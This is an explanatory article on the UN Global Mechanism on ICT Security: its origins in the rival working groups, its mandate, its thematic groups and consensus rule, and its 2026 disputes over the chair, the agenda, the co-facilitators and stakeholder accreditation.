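# The United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security

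## What the Global Mechanism is and why states created it

The Global Mechanism is the permanent United Nations forum in which governments discuss how states use and protect information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers, networks and the services that run on them. Its full name is the "Global Mechanism on developments in the field of ICTs in the context of ...". All 193 UN member states may take part. It first met in March 2026 and replaces a series of temporary groups that had worked on the subject since 2004.

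The Global Mechanism is a subsidiary body of the UN General Assembly. It reports to the First Committee, the Assembly committee for disarmament and international security, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is its secretariat. States agreed on these points in Annex C of a progress report, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2024), which also describes the body as "single-track", meaning that no second UN process would run beside it on the same subject. A year later they added further terms in Annex I of a final report, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), and the two annexes together are the closest thing the Mechanism has to a charter.

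The phrase "in the context of international security" narrows the subject to how cyber threats could affect peace between states. One government's attack on another's power grid clearly falls within it. A gang's theft of card numbers is ordinarily a matter for the police, and states negotiated a separate treaty on such crime, the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The difference is one of degree. In the 2025 report, states noted that criminal activity could grow until it seriously disrupts the work of governments and potentially affects international peace. They raised the same concern about ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Technical standards are also set elsewhere, by engineering bodies and agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union. States can use the Mechanism to urge suppliers to adopt good security practice, but they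 don't write protocols there.

### From expert groups to a single track

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution about developments in "information and telecommunications in the context of international security". The General Assembly adopted it without a vote as resolution 53/70, according to a history of the talks by Diplo (2025), an organisation that trains diplomats. From 2004, Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) continued the work in closed meetings. The UN Secretary-General considered geographical and political balance when choosing the participating states, and the sixth and last group had only 25 members, according to a UNODA fact sheet.

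Four of the six groups agreed on a substantive report. The 2015 report had the most influence because all member states agreed, in resolution 70/237, to be guided by it in their use of ICTs, as the first open United Nations working group recalled in 2021. Most of these states had not been members of the group that drafted it.

In 2018 Russia and its partners proposed an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), a temporary body that any member state could join, while the United States led a competing resolution for another expert group. The General Assembly passed both. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the votes as 119 to 46 for the working group (resolution 73/27) and 138 to 12 for the expert group (resolution 73/266). For the next few years the two bodies discussed the same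 questions in parallel. Both reached agreed reports in 2021, but small delegations had to divide their few staff between them.

States began arguing about what should come next before either body had finished. In 2020 France and other states proposed a programme of action, a standing platform to help governments carry out what they had already agreed. Russia and its partners preferred another working group and won a divided vote to create one with a five-year term. This second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025 under Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Its mandate, in resolution 75/240, included establishing "regular institutional dialogue", which in practice meant designing the body that would replace it.

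Each format stood for a policy. The European Union, South Korea and Argentina were among those that spoke up for the programme of action in the early sessions, as was Egypt. For France, Switzerland and Canada the main job was implementation: the agreed norms were sound, and too few governments had put them into practice. Russia and Iran, which argued for keeping the working-group format, wanted room for new norms and eventually for legally binding obligations. From their side, a permanent body built around implementation could look like a way of freezing a voluntary rulebook in place. (The dispute over a binding treaty has outlived the choice of format and belongs with the Mechanism's decision rule.)

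The two camps took the argument back to the General Assembly in December 2022, and the Assembly again said yes to both:

| Resolution | Lead sponsor | What it favoured | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77/37 | France | A programme of action, after the working group ended | 156 | 7 | 14 |
| 77/36 | Russia | Working out all proposals inside the working group, by consensus | 112 | 52 | 8 |

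Because the UN has 193 members, those totals mean that at least 75 states voted for both texts. Much of the membership therefore belonged to neither camp, and many of these governments feared a return to parallel bodies. Brazil, India, South Africa and Indonesia were among those calling for a single forum in 2023. The General Assembly still adopted another pair of resolutions that year, 78/16 for the programme of action and 78/237 for the rival design.

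By then the positions had moved closer than the votes suggest. Dominioni and Persi Paoli list Russia among the delegations that spoke in favour of a permanent mechanism in March 2023, and a concept paper from Belarus and other states described a permanent working group with the power to take decisions. In July 2023 the OEWG agreed that its successor would be permanent, state-led and single-track. Annex C followed in July 2024 and cites both resolutions, 78/16 and 78/237, as background. Supporters of the programme of action got a standing body with a duty to work on implementation, while Russia and its partners got consensus decisions and a mandate that leaves new rules possible.

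The Mechanism's unwieldy name reflects the compromise. The first half repeats the title of Russia's 1998 resolution almost word for word, and the second half comes from the French proposal for a "Programme of Action to Advance Responsible State Behaviour". Both sides have claimed the Mechanism as their own. The UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) collects what delegations put on record when they adopted the final report. In it, the EU and Malta trace the Mechanism to the French initiative of 2020, while Russia calls it the successor to the working group. Egypt, by contrast, said its priority had been to avoid a vacuum or "competitive initiatives".

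### The framework it inherits

The Mechanism builds on earlier agreements that states call the framework for responsible state behaviour. The framework has five pillars: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. Under the first pillar, states keep a shared account of the threats that concern them, such as attacks on undersea cables and, more recently, AI-generated malware.

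The norms are 11 voluntary standards of conduct. Under these norms, among other things, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, the systems behind essential services such as health care and energy. They also should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICTs, or interfere with other countries' authorised cyber emergency teams. When another country's critical infrastructure comes under attack, states should respond to appropriate requests for help.

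These commitments are looser than they sound in summary. The infrastructure norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it doesn't prohibit operations that the law already permits. Each government decides for itself which of its systems count as critical. The territory norm depends on what a state knew, which is hard for outsiders to show. States have also drafted a checklist of practical steps for implementing the norms, and in 2025 they left the Mechanism to finalise it.

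States agree that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to their use of ICTs. The 2025 UN General Assembly report repeats the Charter's rule against the threat or use of force and its duty to settle disputes peacefully. States also agreed that a cyber operation too limited to count as force may still violate another country's sovereignty or the rule against intervention. They have not agreed on how these rules apply in specific cases. In its statement on the report, Russia rejected the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing law to ICTs, and Cuba objected to attempts to force the law of armed conflict onto cyberspace. Australia and Brazil regretted that the report did not include more of the discussion on the law.

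Confidence-building measures are practical arrangements to stop a misread incident from becoming a crisis. States have agreed on eight voluntary measures. The most concrete is the Global Points of Contact Directory, which opened on 9 May 2024. Governments nominate officials for separate diplomatic and technical roles, so that a country that traces an attack to servers abroad can quickly find someone there to ask. The UN secretariat sends a "ping" every six months to test whether the contacts answer, and in March 2025 it helped run four days of simulation exercises. Russia takes credit for the idea and presents the directory as proof that consensus can produce something useful. In July 2025, states were still urging governments without a listed contact to name one.

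Capacity-building means providing training, tools and institutions to countries that have too few of them. It has the broadest support of the five pillars but little funding so far. In the 2025 report, states decided to build an online portal for cooperation and capacity-building, but agreed only to keep discussing a UN voluntary fund. Egypt said the outcome was well below its expectations and warned that the Mechanism's thematic group on capacity-building would fall short of its potential without "adequate, sufficient and predictable resources".

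### What it may do, and what it has no power to do

Paragraphs 8 to 10 of Annex C set out the Mechanism's mandate. Its general aim, which every delegation can support, is an open, secure, stable, accessible, peaceful and interoperable ICT environment. Its specific functions are to strengthen the ICT security capacity of all states, advance implementation of the framework, and develop the framework further.

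The camps had disagreed over whether to prioritise implementation or further development. Annex C includes both without ranking them, so the argument continues within the Mechanism. On the day of adoption, a group of eleven states including Russia, China and Iran complained that the final report favoured implementing voluntary norms at the expense of new and binding ones. Switzerland asked for implementation to come first.

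Annex C is more specific about capacity-building. In it, states described matching countries' needs with resources and technical assistance as an important function of the new body, and recognised that some governments need help to take part on an equal footing. A delegation without a cyber specialist can attend every meeting and still have little to contribute on questions such as how the law of state responsibility applies to a botnet.

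Neither annex gives the Mechanism the power to attribute attacks, that is, to formally identify the state behind them. China proposed a multilateral mechanism for cooperation on attribution under the UN in February 2025, and Dominioni and Persi Paoli list it among the functions states put forward, but the agreed terms do not include it. Niger asked for more concrete guidance on attribution and on remedies for victim states when it joined consensus on the final report. For now, a government that believes it knows who attacked it can say so in a meeting, but the Mechanism has no investigators to test the accusation and no procedure for ruling on it.

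The Mechanism also has no means of enforcement. The norms are voluntary, and the annexes provide for no inspections, complaints procedure or penalties. The Mechanism cannot bind states by its own decisions, because it is a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, which can itself only make recommendations to governments on matters of peace and security. If states used the forum to negotiate a treaty, that treaty would bind the countries that chose to join it.

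Companies such as software makers and cloud providers may apply to take part in a consultative role, but their legal duties come from national law. The 2025 report says only that states should encourage the private sector to play "an appropriate role" in improving security, in line with the laws of the countries where it operates.

This process probably could not have produced a stronger body. The working group needed consensus, and its members included governments that regularly accuse one another of cyberattacks. The states most likely to be named as culprits would have had to agree to any text that let a UN forum name or punish them.

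The OEWG adopted its final report, with Annex I, on 11 July 2025, the last day of its last session. Several delegations had reservations but did not block adoption. The Arab Group objected to the lack of a dedicated thematic group on international law, and the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs because they referred to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals.

The General Assembly then endorsed the report, including the terms of the Global Mechanism, in resolution 80/16. The UN's catalogue entry, the UN General Assembly's *Open-ended Working Group on Security of and in the Use of Information* (2025), records adoption without a vote on 1 December 2025. Some accounts give the date as 5 December, which is when the UN issued the text. Member states met for the organizational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session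 of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), just within the deadline they had set in Annex C.

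## How the plenary, the thematic groups and the review cycle work

The organizational session of March 2026 opened a five-year cycle. Under paragraph 12 of Annex C to the United Nations' *Report of the open-ended working group* (2024), the cycle consists of two phases of two years each, followed by a one-year review. States elect one chair for each two-year phase and another for the review year, taking fair regional representation into account each time.

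They chose Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador for the first phase. *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) gives her term as 2026–2027; it was published by Digital Watch, a policy-tracking service linked to Diplo. Annex C gives no calendar years, but if the first phase covers 2026 and 2027, the review falls in 2030. The exact dates below come from UNODA, and the later rows follow from the two annexes.

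| When | Meeting | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 March 2026 | Organizational session | López |
| 20–24 July 2026 | First plenary | López |
| 7–11 December 2026 | First thematic group meetings | López |
| 2027 | Second plenary and another week of thematic groups | López |
| 2028–2029 | One plenary and one week of thematic groups each year | A new chair for two years |
| 2030 | Review Conference | A separate chair for one year |

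States had agreed in Annex C to hold the first plenary by June 2026, but it opened on 20 July. They had also planned to adopt the agenda at the organizational session. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that one of the meetings before July ended without agreement on the agenda. Delegates adopted it only on the plenary's first day.

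The Mechanism also meets less often than the OEWG, which it replaced. Between December 2023 and July 2025 the OEWG held six sessions, most of them a week long, and agreed on a report each July. The Mechanism meets for two weeks a year and can take decisions in only one of them.

### What each format may do

That week is the plenary, held at UN headquarters in New York. Delegates work through the five pillars and consider what the thematic groups have sent them. The chair may propose a decision at any point in the session, and it becomes final once states agree to it by consensus. *Elements for the Open-Ended Action-Oriented Permanent Mechanism on ICT Security*, a 2024 draft of the Mechanism's terms available from Digital Watch, would also have required the plenary to adopt a progress report every two years. States left that requirement out of Annex C, so a plenary can close without an agreed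 text and still follow its rules.

In Annex I of the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states created two dedicated thematic groups (DTGs) for detailed discussion. DTG 1 covers specific security challenges and DTG 2 covers capacity-building. Each meeting can start with expert briefings, move on to a discussion of selected issues, and finish with draft recommendations. The chair prepares guiding questions in advance. Because states agreed not to hold meetings in parallel, the two groups have to share one week a year, which would give each two and a half days if split evenly.

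Neither thematic group can make decisions. Delegates may attend in person or online, and by UN practice such hybrid meetings count as informal. Annex C also provides for decisions only during a plenary session, so a group could not adopt its own recommendations even if it met entirely in person in New York.

Online access matters most to governments that can't afford to travel, though it doesn't fully replace attending in person. Speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum in February 2025, Tonga pointed out that a 10 a.m. meeting in New York starts between 1 and 5 a.m. in many Pacific capitals.

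The chair, in consultation with states, may also call intersessional meetings for further work on a particular issue or report. States have agreed to hold regular global roundtables on capacity-building, where officials meet the people who run training programmes. The OEWG convened the first in May 2024.

The Mechanism may add thematic groups for a fixed period and hold roundtables on other subjects, but both require consensus. Under the 2024 draft, the chair could have convened extra groups without consensus and picked their facilitators. The final terms therefore give the chair less room to respond to new problems between reviews.

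### The path of a recommendation

Suppose an engineer who repairs undersea cables briefs DTG 1 in December 2026. The engineer explains that after suspected sabotage, repair ships lose days waiting for permission to enter a country's waters because nobody knows which office grants it. Several delegations like the idea of each government naming that office in advance.

The group's co-facilitators, the diplomats who run its meetings, consult delegations and write the idea up as a draft recommendation. They present it at the 2027 plenary, and the chair puts it forward for adoption. A single objection blocks it unless someone finds wording that the objector can accept. If nobody objects, it becomes a decision of the Mechanism. The First Committee can take it up that autumn, and the General Assembly can endorse it before the end of the year. The resolution would come about twelve months after the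 initial briefing and would not bind governments.

The least settled part of the process is how recommendations pass from the thematic groups to the plenary. Under Annex I, the co-facilitators may transmit draft recommendations "in consultation with States", which leaves open whether every state in the group must agree first. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), a summary and transcript of the July 2025 debate, records that some delegations were uneasy about this. A year later, López was still consulting states on how to pass the groups' results to the 2027 plenary. If states decide that the groups also need consensus, an opposing state could block a proposal in a group's informal meeting or later in the plenary.

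### How four groups became two

The 2024 draft provided for four thematic groups. One would have dealt with international law, one with confidence-building measures and one with capacity-building. The fourth would have worked across the pillars on problems such as protecting critical infrastructure or cooperating after a serious incident. In Annex C, states left the number of groups open and gave themselves another year to decide.

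Small delegations wanted as few thematic groups as possible. A foreign ministry with one cyber specialist can't prepare properly for four sets of expert meetings a year. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 6* (2025) records that in the debate on 21 February 2025, Tonga asked for a limited number so that Pacific missions could keep up. South Africa, Kenya and Slovakia took similar positions, and Israel wanted two or three groups at most.

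France objected to how the draft divided the work. With Italy, it proposed groups on resilience, cooperation and stability, each drawing on all five pillars. Canada made the fullest case for this approach, arguing that after years of separate discussions the pillars were "at risk of becoming silos". It said delegations described threats under one heading but rarely discussed how to respond, because any response also involves norms, existing law, confidence-building and training. In Canada's view, a group that started with a practical problem, heard what countries needed and then looked for solutions would have to connect the pillars. The European Union, Australia and the United States also preferred cross-cutting groups.

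Switzerland, Thailand, Ghana and Zimbabwe still wanted a group for international law. They argued that focused legal discussions would give more governments the expertise to take part and would clarify how the law applies. Their argument has force because settling how the law applies to specific cases is work for legal advisers, who have little reason to travel to New York for a general debate that spends only an hour on the law.

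Russia also backed separate groups, including one on law, and its support probably made the idea harder for other governments to accept. In the 2024 draft, the law group's task included "the development of additional legally binding obligations, as appropriate". The proposal could therefore appeal both to governments that wanted clarity about existing law and to those that wanted a treaty, but anyone who opposed a treaty had a reason to resist the proposal.

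On 8 July 2025, the draft text still had three thematic groups: one cross-cutting, one on law and one on capacity-building. The Digital Watch summary of that day's debate describes wide support for three groups, and Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, was among those in favour. The version that states adopted on 11 July, the last day of negotiations, left out the law group, leaving two. Opponents of the law group didn't need a majority to block it, because the working group decided by consensus.

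Under Annex I, a meeting of a dedicated thematic group moves from expert briefings to countries' needs and then to possible measures. This order closely follows the sequence that Canada had praised in the French paper. The "rotating agenda" of specific issues resembles a Brazilian suggestion. International law keeps its own place in the plenary, but in the groups, any time spent on a legal question now reduces the time for the practical problem under discussion.

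### The first plenary, July 2026

Delegates adopted an agenda for both the 2026 and 2027 plenaries on 20 July without objection, so they should not have to repeat that fight next year. The rest of the week followed the pillars. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary that the UN's disarmament research institute prepared with AI tools and then checked, gives the order:

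- 20–21 July: threats, then norms
- 22 July: international law, a dialogue with stakeholders, and the start of confidence-building measures
- 23 July: confidence-building measures, including the contacts directory, then capacity-building
- 24 July: the remaining speakers on capacity-building, and closing remarks

Several delegations called ransomware the most acute and costly threat, and speakers recalled attacks on Ireland in 2021 and Tonga in 2023. Others raised damage to undersea cables, the sale of commercial spyware, and states' use of criminal groups or hacktivists whose actions they can disown. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, as namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) recounts from the Russian side.

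The secretariat counted 324 statements, half of them by women. Nine meetings of the usual three hours allow about five minutes per statement, which suits prepared speeches better than negotiation. Delegations sometimes answered one another. On the last morning, Russia used its right of reply to respond to Italy, which had spoken of attacks on Ukraine's civilian infrastructure, and Ukraine then answered Russia. The exchange is in the machine-generated transcript of the closing meeting, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

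The plenary produced no substantive outcome. UNIDIR records the adoption of only one text, the agenda, and the closing meeting ended without a report or recommendation for states to approve. After each topic, López gave a short oral summary of where views seemed closest. She called these summaries preliminary, and they do not bind any state. Some of this was to be expected, since the thematic groups had not yet met and had nothing to submit. That explanation will not apply to the 2027 plenary, because the groups will have met by then.

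Some speeches contained ideas that a thematic group could use. Kuwait proposed a bank of scenarios in which governments would voluntarily explain how they think the law applies to a given case. This was meant to separate disagreements about the law from disagreements about the facts, which is close to what supporters of a law group had wanted. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, complained that building a competent team takes years, but donors fund short projects and impose differing reporting rules.

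The secretariat also had to report on the Global ICT Security Cooperation and Capacity-Building Portal. States had asked for this update before the plenary and received it on the last day. Under the 2025 plan, the portal will start as the Mechanism's website, with a list of events and a place to share good practice. A catalogue of training programmes, with instructions for applying, could follow. India has pledged money to build and maintain the portal. The secretariat said India's support made the work possible while the UN is short of cash. It gave no launch date.

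### Preparing for December

López set out the work up to December in her closing remarks. She told delegates that the groups had no earlier model to copy and that there was no time for "an endless negotiation over every word of an initial proposal". A later letter, dated 31 August, contained her proposal for the groups' topics and an invitation to a town-hall consultation.

López's letter of 10 September dealt with the pool of experts from which the groups draw their speakers. Governments nominate the members, and she wanted a mix of specialisms and regions. The pool matters because the speakers' briefings open each meeting and are likely to shape what delegates discuss. A further letter on 16 November, three weeks before the first meeting, covered the pool again and circulated the guiding questions.

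DTG 2 will discuss the foundational capacities that countries need to protect critical infrastructure and carry out the framework. Much of its subject will overlap with that of DTG 1, which will look at emerging threats to critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands were named co-facilitators of DTG 2 after months of argument over who had the right to choose them.

Zimbabwe's July statement suggests what "foundational" could mean in practice: a national strategy and laws, an emergency response team, secure ways to share information, and enough trained staff. Thailand had asked DTG 2 to prioritize both legal and policy help and more advanced subjects, such as encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The chosen topic seems to put the basics first. That order is more useful for many governments, since a country without a response team has little use for a plan to replace its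 encryption. The Netherlands said it wanted the group to bring needs and resources together.

Meeting in December will be expensive for some of the countries that DTG 2 is meant to help. In July 2025, Brazil advised against December meetings because hotel prices in New York are "notoriously high" that month, and said that rooms often cost delegates more than flights.

López also announced that El Salvador would present a resolution to the First Committee in autumn 2026 endorsing both the plenary and the thematic group session. She expected states to adopt it without a vote. The committee does most of its work in October and early November, so the resolution could approve holding the December meetings but not their results. Approval of the results would have to wait for the 2027 plenary and the First Committee session after it.

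### What the Review Conference may change

The Review Conference meets every fifth year to assess how well the Mechanism works and set its direction for the next four years. It may also amend anything in Annex C, including the length of the chairs' terms, the frequency of plenaries and the decision rule. The 2024 draft had a review every four years, so the final terms delay the first opportunity to make such changes by a year.

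When states were arguing over the thematic groups in February 2025, the OEWG's chair, Burhan Gafoor, pointed to the review and said they could adjust the design later based on experience. This made it easier to accept a structure that few delegations fully liked. Supporters of a thematic group on law can try again in 2030, or propose a temporary one before then.

But the conference, too, amends the terms by consensus, so any state can keep a rule it likes by objecting to the change. This makes the plenary and the decision rule very hard to alter.

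The thematic groups are in a weaker position because, under Annex I, the present two continue only until the first Review Conference, which then decides how many groups there will be and what they will cover. The annex has no fallback if states fail to agree. Governments that want to keep the groups will therefore need a new consensus, and an opponent may be able to end them just by withholding agreement.

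## Who decides and who may take part

Only states can make decisions in the Global Mechanism. Under paragraph 17 of Annex C, they take "all decisions based on the principle of consensus", so a proposal passes if no state objects. This is less strict than unanimity, which would require every state to vote yes. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass and record its reservations, as the United States did with four paragraphs of the 2025 report.

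The General Assembly decides most questions by a simple majority vote, but the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important ones, including recommendations on peace and security. In March 2026, states confirmed that the Assembly's rules of procedure also apply to the Mechanism, on the understanding that consensus replaces voting. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records the exchange.

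A single objection can therefore stop the Mechanism from adopting a recommendation, creating a thematic group or changing its own terms. Other states can still discuss the subject, and the chair can still sum up the debate on her own authority, although Iran opposes written summaries by the co-facilitators because it thinks they can never be fully objective. Any state can also take a blocked idea to the First Committee as a draft resolution, which a majority can pass. The Assembly created two rival groups by such votes in 2018. States have since promised to keep to a single track, so taking this route would be politically difficult, though still possible.

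Chile defended the consensus rule in March, arguing that agreements reached by consensus have more legitimacy and are easier to put into practice. Mexico warned at the same session that consensus should not work as a veto on discussion, according to Digital Watch.

### The procedural quarrels of 2026

The first dispute began before the Mechanism had a chair. On 6 February, Costa Rica nominated Egriselda López for the post on behalf of the Latin American and Caribbean states. On 13 March, UNODA asked all governments to agree to her candidacy under a silence procedure, which counts governments as consenting unless they object by a set deadline. No government objected by the deadline.

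At the opening meeting, Russia called the step unauthorized. It argued that the General Assembly's resolutions provided only for an election at the session itself, and that the letter had in effect deprived other states of the chance to nominate someone. Russia still let the election go ahead, and states chose López by acclamation. The complaint had some basis, since neither annex mentions a silence procedure for choosing a chair. But the OEWG had already used a silence procedure in April 2022 to settle its own rules for outside participants, as the UN General Assembly report of 2025 records.

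The agenda took longer. López had drafted one for all four plenaries from 2026 to 2029, with the five pillars as headings. Iran and Russia wanted the wording to follow paragraph 9 of Annex C. The European Union refused, saying that singling out one paragraph would reopen the 2025 agreement. The United States wanted the plenary to set its own agenda in July.

The argument over headings probably mattered because states had left open the possibility of new binding obligations in paragraph 9. An agenda that repeated its language would have given treaty proposals a firmer place in every plenary. López later limited the draft agenda to 2026 and 2027, and states adopted it in July. Before the adoption, she sent delegations an indicative programme so that they could prepare.

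The dispute over co-facilitators was more serious because the annexes refer to facilitators but do not settle who chooses them. In March, López announced that she would appoint two co-facilitators for each thematic group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. She cited the General Assembly's practice of having its president appoint co-facilitators. Russia answered that co-facilitators were officials with political duties, like the officers whom states had elected for the cybercrime treaty talks. López replied that those talks had their own rules.

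Iran made the best textual argument against letting the chair appoint facilitators. It recalled that an early draft of the terms had allowed this, and that negotiators had removed the provision because they could not agree on it. That history weakens any claim that states meant to give her the power, but they did not provide for the plenary to elect facilitators either.

The European Union, the United States, Japan and the African Group supported López. Egypt said developing countries wanted to begin substantive discussions quickly and that the chair needed a team to do so. On 29 June, López named co-facilitators from Australia and Egypt for DTG 1, and from Malaysia and the Netherlands for DTG 2.

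Nicaragua protested at the July plenary on behalf of eight states, including Russia, China, Iran and Cuba. The eight states dissociated themselves from the procedure and said it set no precedent. Venezuela, one of the eight, added that an even split overrepresents developed countries, which are a minority of UN members. Russia, which had asked in March for three of the four posts to go to the Global South, refused to recognise the appointments, according to the United Nations transcript.

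The appointments still stood. The Mechanism could have replaced the co-facilitators only by consensus, which their supporters could have withheld. The consensus rule protects whatever is already in place, so a chair has some freedom to act on matters the terms don't cover. But Russia also said that no report by the co-facilitators would be legitimate without unanimous approval, and it can block any recommendation they bring to the 2027 plenary.

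### A new treaty or existing law

Consensus has a similar effect on the oldest dispute in these talks, over whether states need a treaty on ICT security. States agreed in paragraph 9 of Annex C, as set out by the UN General Assembly, to keep studying how international law applies, to consider whether it has gaps, and to "further consider the development of additional legally-binding obligations". Supporters of a treaty can cite that last phrase as a mandate, while opponents can reply that it commits states only to consider such obligations and doesn't mention negotiating them.

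At the organizational session, Iran said the question of binding obligations could not be deferred indefinitely. Cuba called for such obligations, and Russia suggested the UN Convention against Cybercrime as a possible model. In July the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, speaking as an accredited organization, argued that universal binding agreements would bring more lasting results than voluntary norms.

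The main argument for a treaty is accountability. A state that breaks a voluntary norm breaks no law unless the same act also violates an existing legal duty. In March 2023 Russia and Iran went further and said that accountability for peacetime attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, depends on a binding agreement. Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights in digital policy, gives this account in *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) but opposes a treaty under present conditions. It fears long and bitter negotiations, during which governments could use the uncertainty to evade existing law, and a final text that might weaken human rights protections.

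Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands want to apply existing law first. Japan proposed working through concrete scenarios in DTG 1, with ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure as priorities, according to the United Nations' transcript of the March debate, *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The Netherlands urged governments to publish their legal positions and offered to help those still drafting theirs. By Finland's count, more than half of UN members have already set out a position.

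Some governments take positions between the camps. Pakistan said the answer might be new norms, a binding instrument or a combination of the two. Portugal wants more accountability without a treaty. Over the long term, it wants states to report voluntarily and regularly on their compliance and help one another improve.

Supporters and opponents of a new treaty both have a reason to take part in the scenario work. If lawyers from many countries examined the same attack and found no rule against it, supporters would have evidence of a gap in the law. If the lawyers found that existing law covered the attack, the case for new rules would be weaker.

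Within the Mechanism, Western governments can block a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Russia and its partners can block a statement that existing law is enough. A treaty process, if one starts, is more likely to start outside the Mechanism. The General Assembly launched the cybercrime negotiations by a divided vote in 2019, and a majority there could do the same for ICT security.

### The price of agreement in 2025

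The Mechanism exists because states accepted such ambiguities in July 2025. In March 2026, Algeria said that adopting the final report had required "kicking the can down the road on some matters".

Global Partners Digital thought states had conceded too much. It said successive drafts lost most of their language on international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war. The chair also removed a reference to an October 2024 resolution by the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent on protecting civilians from ICT activities during armed conflict. The reference would have given the new body a starting point for discussing cyber operations in wartime. The organization blamed governments that claim to champion international law for not insisting on it, and asked how they would behave if treaty talks began.

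It also wrote that the final version removed agreed language reaffirming that international law applies. That charge is too broad, since the report's overview still reaffirms the principle. The loss of detail on armed conflict is more serious, because states still disagree about specific cases.

Global Partners Digital warned that the Mechanism's plenaries, thematic groups, optional extra groups and roundtables could repeat one another and exhaust small delegations. That risk looks smaller after the first year because the Mechanism has not created any extra groups.

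Defenders of the compromise argue that without consensus in July 2025, the OEWG would have ended with no agreed terms for the thematic groups or outside participants, and the camps might have gone back to rival resolutions. Global Partners Digital itself called the agreement a major achievement that had been far from certain. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the first plenary that ICT security stood out in her field because states regularly reached consensus on it even when relations were bad.

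A single forum with limited commitments is probably better than two competing ones for a country that has the resources to follow only one process. This trade-off is harder to defend if the forum never agrees on anything beyond the 2025 text.

### How an outside organization gets in

Some of that text concerns stakeholders, the UN's term for participants that are not states, such as businesses, non-governmental organizations (NGOs) and universities. These rules were among the last points negotiators settled. Canada and Chile had proposed a majority vote as a last resort when states could not agree on an applicant. The European think tank interface supported the idea and counted 41 states in favor, but negotiators left the proposal out of the final text.

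Under paragraph 15 of Annex I, accreditation works as follows:

1. NGOs with consultative status at the UN Economic and Social Council, a standing list of recognised organizations, tell the secretariat that they want to take part.
2. Other applicants describe their purpose and relevant work during a yearly application window. They get in if no member state objects.
3. A state that objects must inform the chair. Giving a general reason is voluntary.
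4. The chair passes on what she has received to all states and may consult them for up to three months to resolve the objection.
5. She reports to the next plenary, where states may discuss the matter. If there is consensus, the Mechanism can then admit some or all of the blocked applicants.

The last step is weak because the objecting state is part of the consensus, so an applicant can succeed only if that state changes its mind. A single government can therefore keep an organization out. States are supposed to use their power to object "judiciously", but each state judges for itself whether it has done so.

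Accreditation lasts for the rest of the five-year cycle. It allows an organization to attend plenaries and Review Conferences and to speak in a dedicated session. The chair may also let it speak after states if time remains. Stakeholders may submit written papers, and the chair must hold informal consultations with all interested stakeholders, accredited or not. Stakeholders may not take part in negotiations or decisions, and their contributions must be technical and "apolitical in nature".

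### The 2026 accreditation round

The first application window ran from 7 to 30 April 2026, and states had until 20 May to object. States blocked 50 of the 92 applicants, 43 of them at Russia's request, according to Tech Policy Press' *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*. The Netherlands gave the same figures at the plenary. Canada said there were more objections than in any recent UN cybersecurity talks.

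Other counts differ. *EU Statement UN Global Mechanism ICTs International Security First Substantive Session*, the written text from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives 43 objections among 70 applicants, but the EU's delegate said 50 out of 70 aloud. NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association that won accreditation, also reports 70 NGO applicants and attributes the figure to the secretariat. The larger total may include organizations already on the UN's consultative list. On either total, states turned away more than half of the applicants.

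López contacted eight "concerned states" about the objections, but all eight kept to their positions, and she told the plenary that she had been unable to add any organizations. Only Russia and the EU's members were named in the July debate as having blocked organizations.

The organizations shut out included the EU Institute for Security Studies, a cyber law centre at the University of Łódź in Poland, and the Estonia-based group Cyber Law International. Italy said Russia had blocked four Italian applicants. The United Kingdom said six of the organizations Russia blocked had previously taken part in the OEWG.

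Chatham House (the Royal Institute of International Affairs), a London research institute, spoke as an accredited organization at the stakeholder session on 22 July, according to the United Nations transcript. It said that many states want to carry out the framework but lack the money or staff to use existing guidance, and that outside specialists could help. It also regretted that many others working on the subject had been refused accreditation.

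The Internet Society and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, also spoke, so Russia had not excluded every Western or technical body. Fourteen organizations had asked to speak. At four minutes each, their speeches would take less than an hour of a week-long plenary.

### Expertise against politicization

Small states made the most persuasive case against the objections. Kiribati said that outside partners had helped shape its national strategy and legal frameworks, and that each exclusion affects countries without their own experts more. New Zealand said it did not always have ready access to international specialists either. More than 30 organizations and experts protested in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026).

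Russia replied that it had used a right that every state had agreed to. It said the organizations it blocked had made unfounded political accusations about cyberattacks or spread propaganda against particular countries, and so could not contribute impartially. Nicaragua agreed that politically active groups would struggle to be impartial. This position reflects a concern that a government could use a friendly institute to repeat its accusations in a forum reserved for states. Estonia answered that criticism of a government is not propaganda, and that states are free to rebut it.

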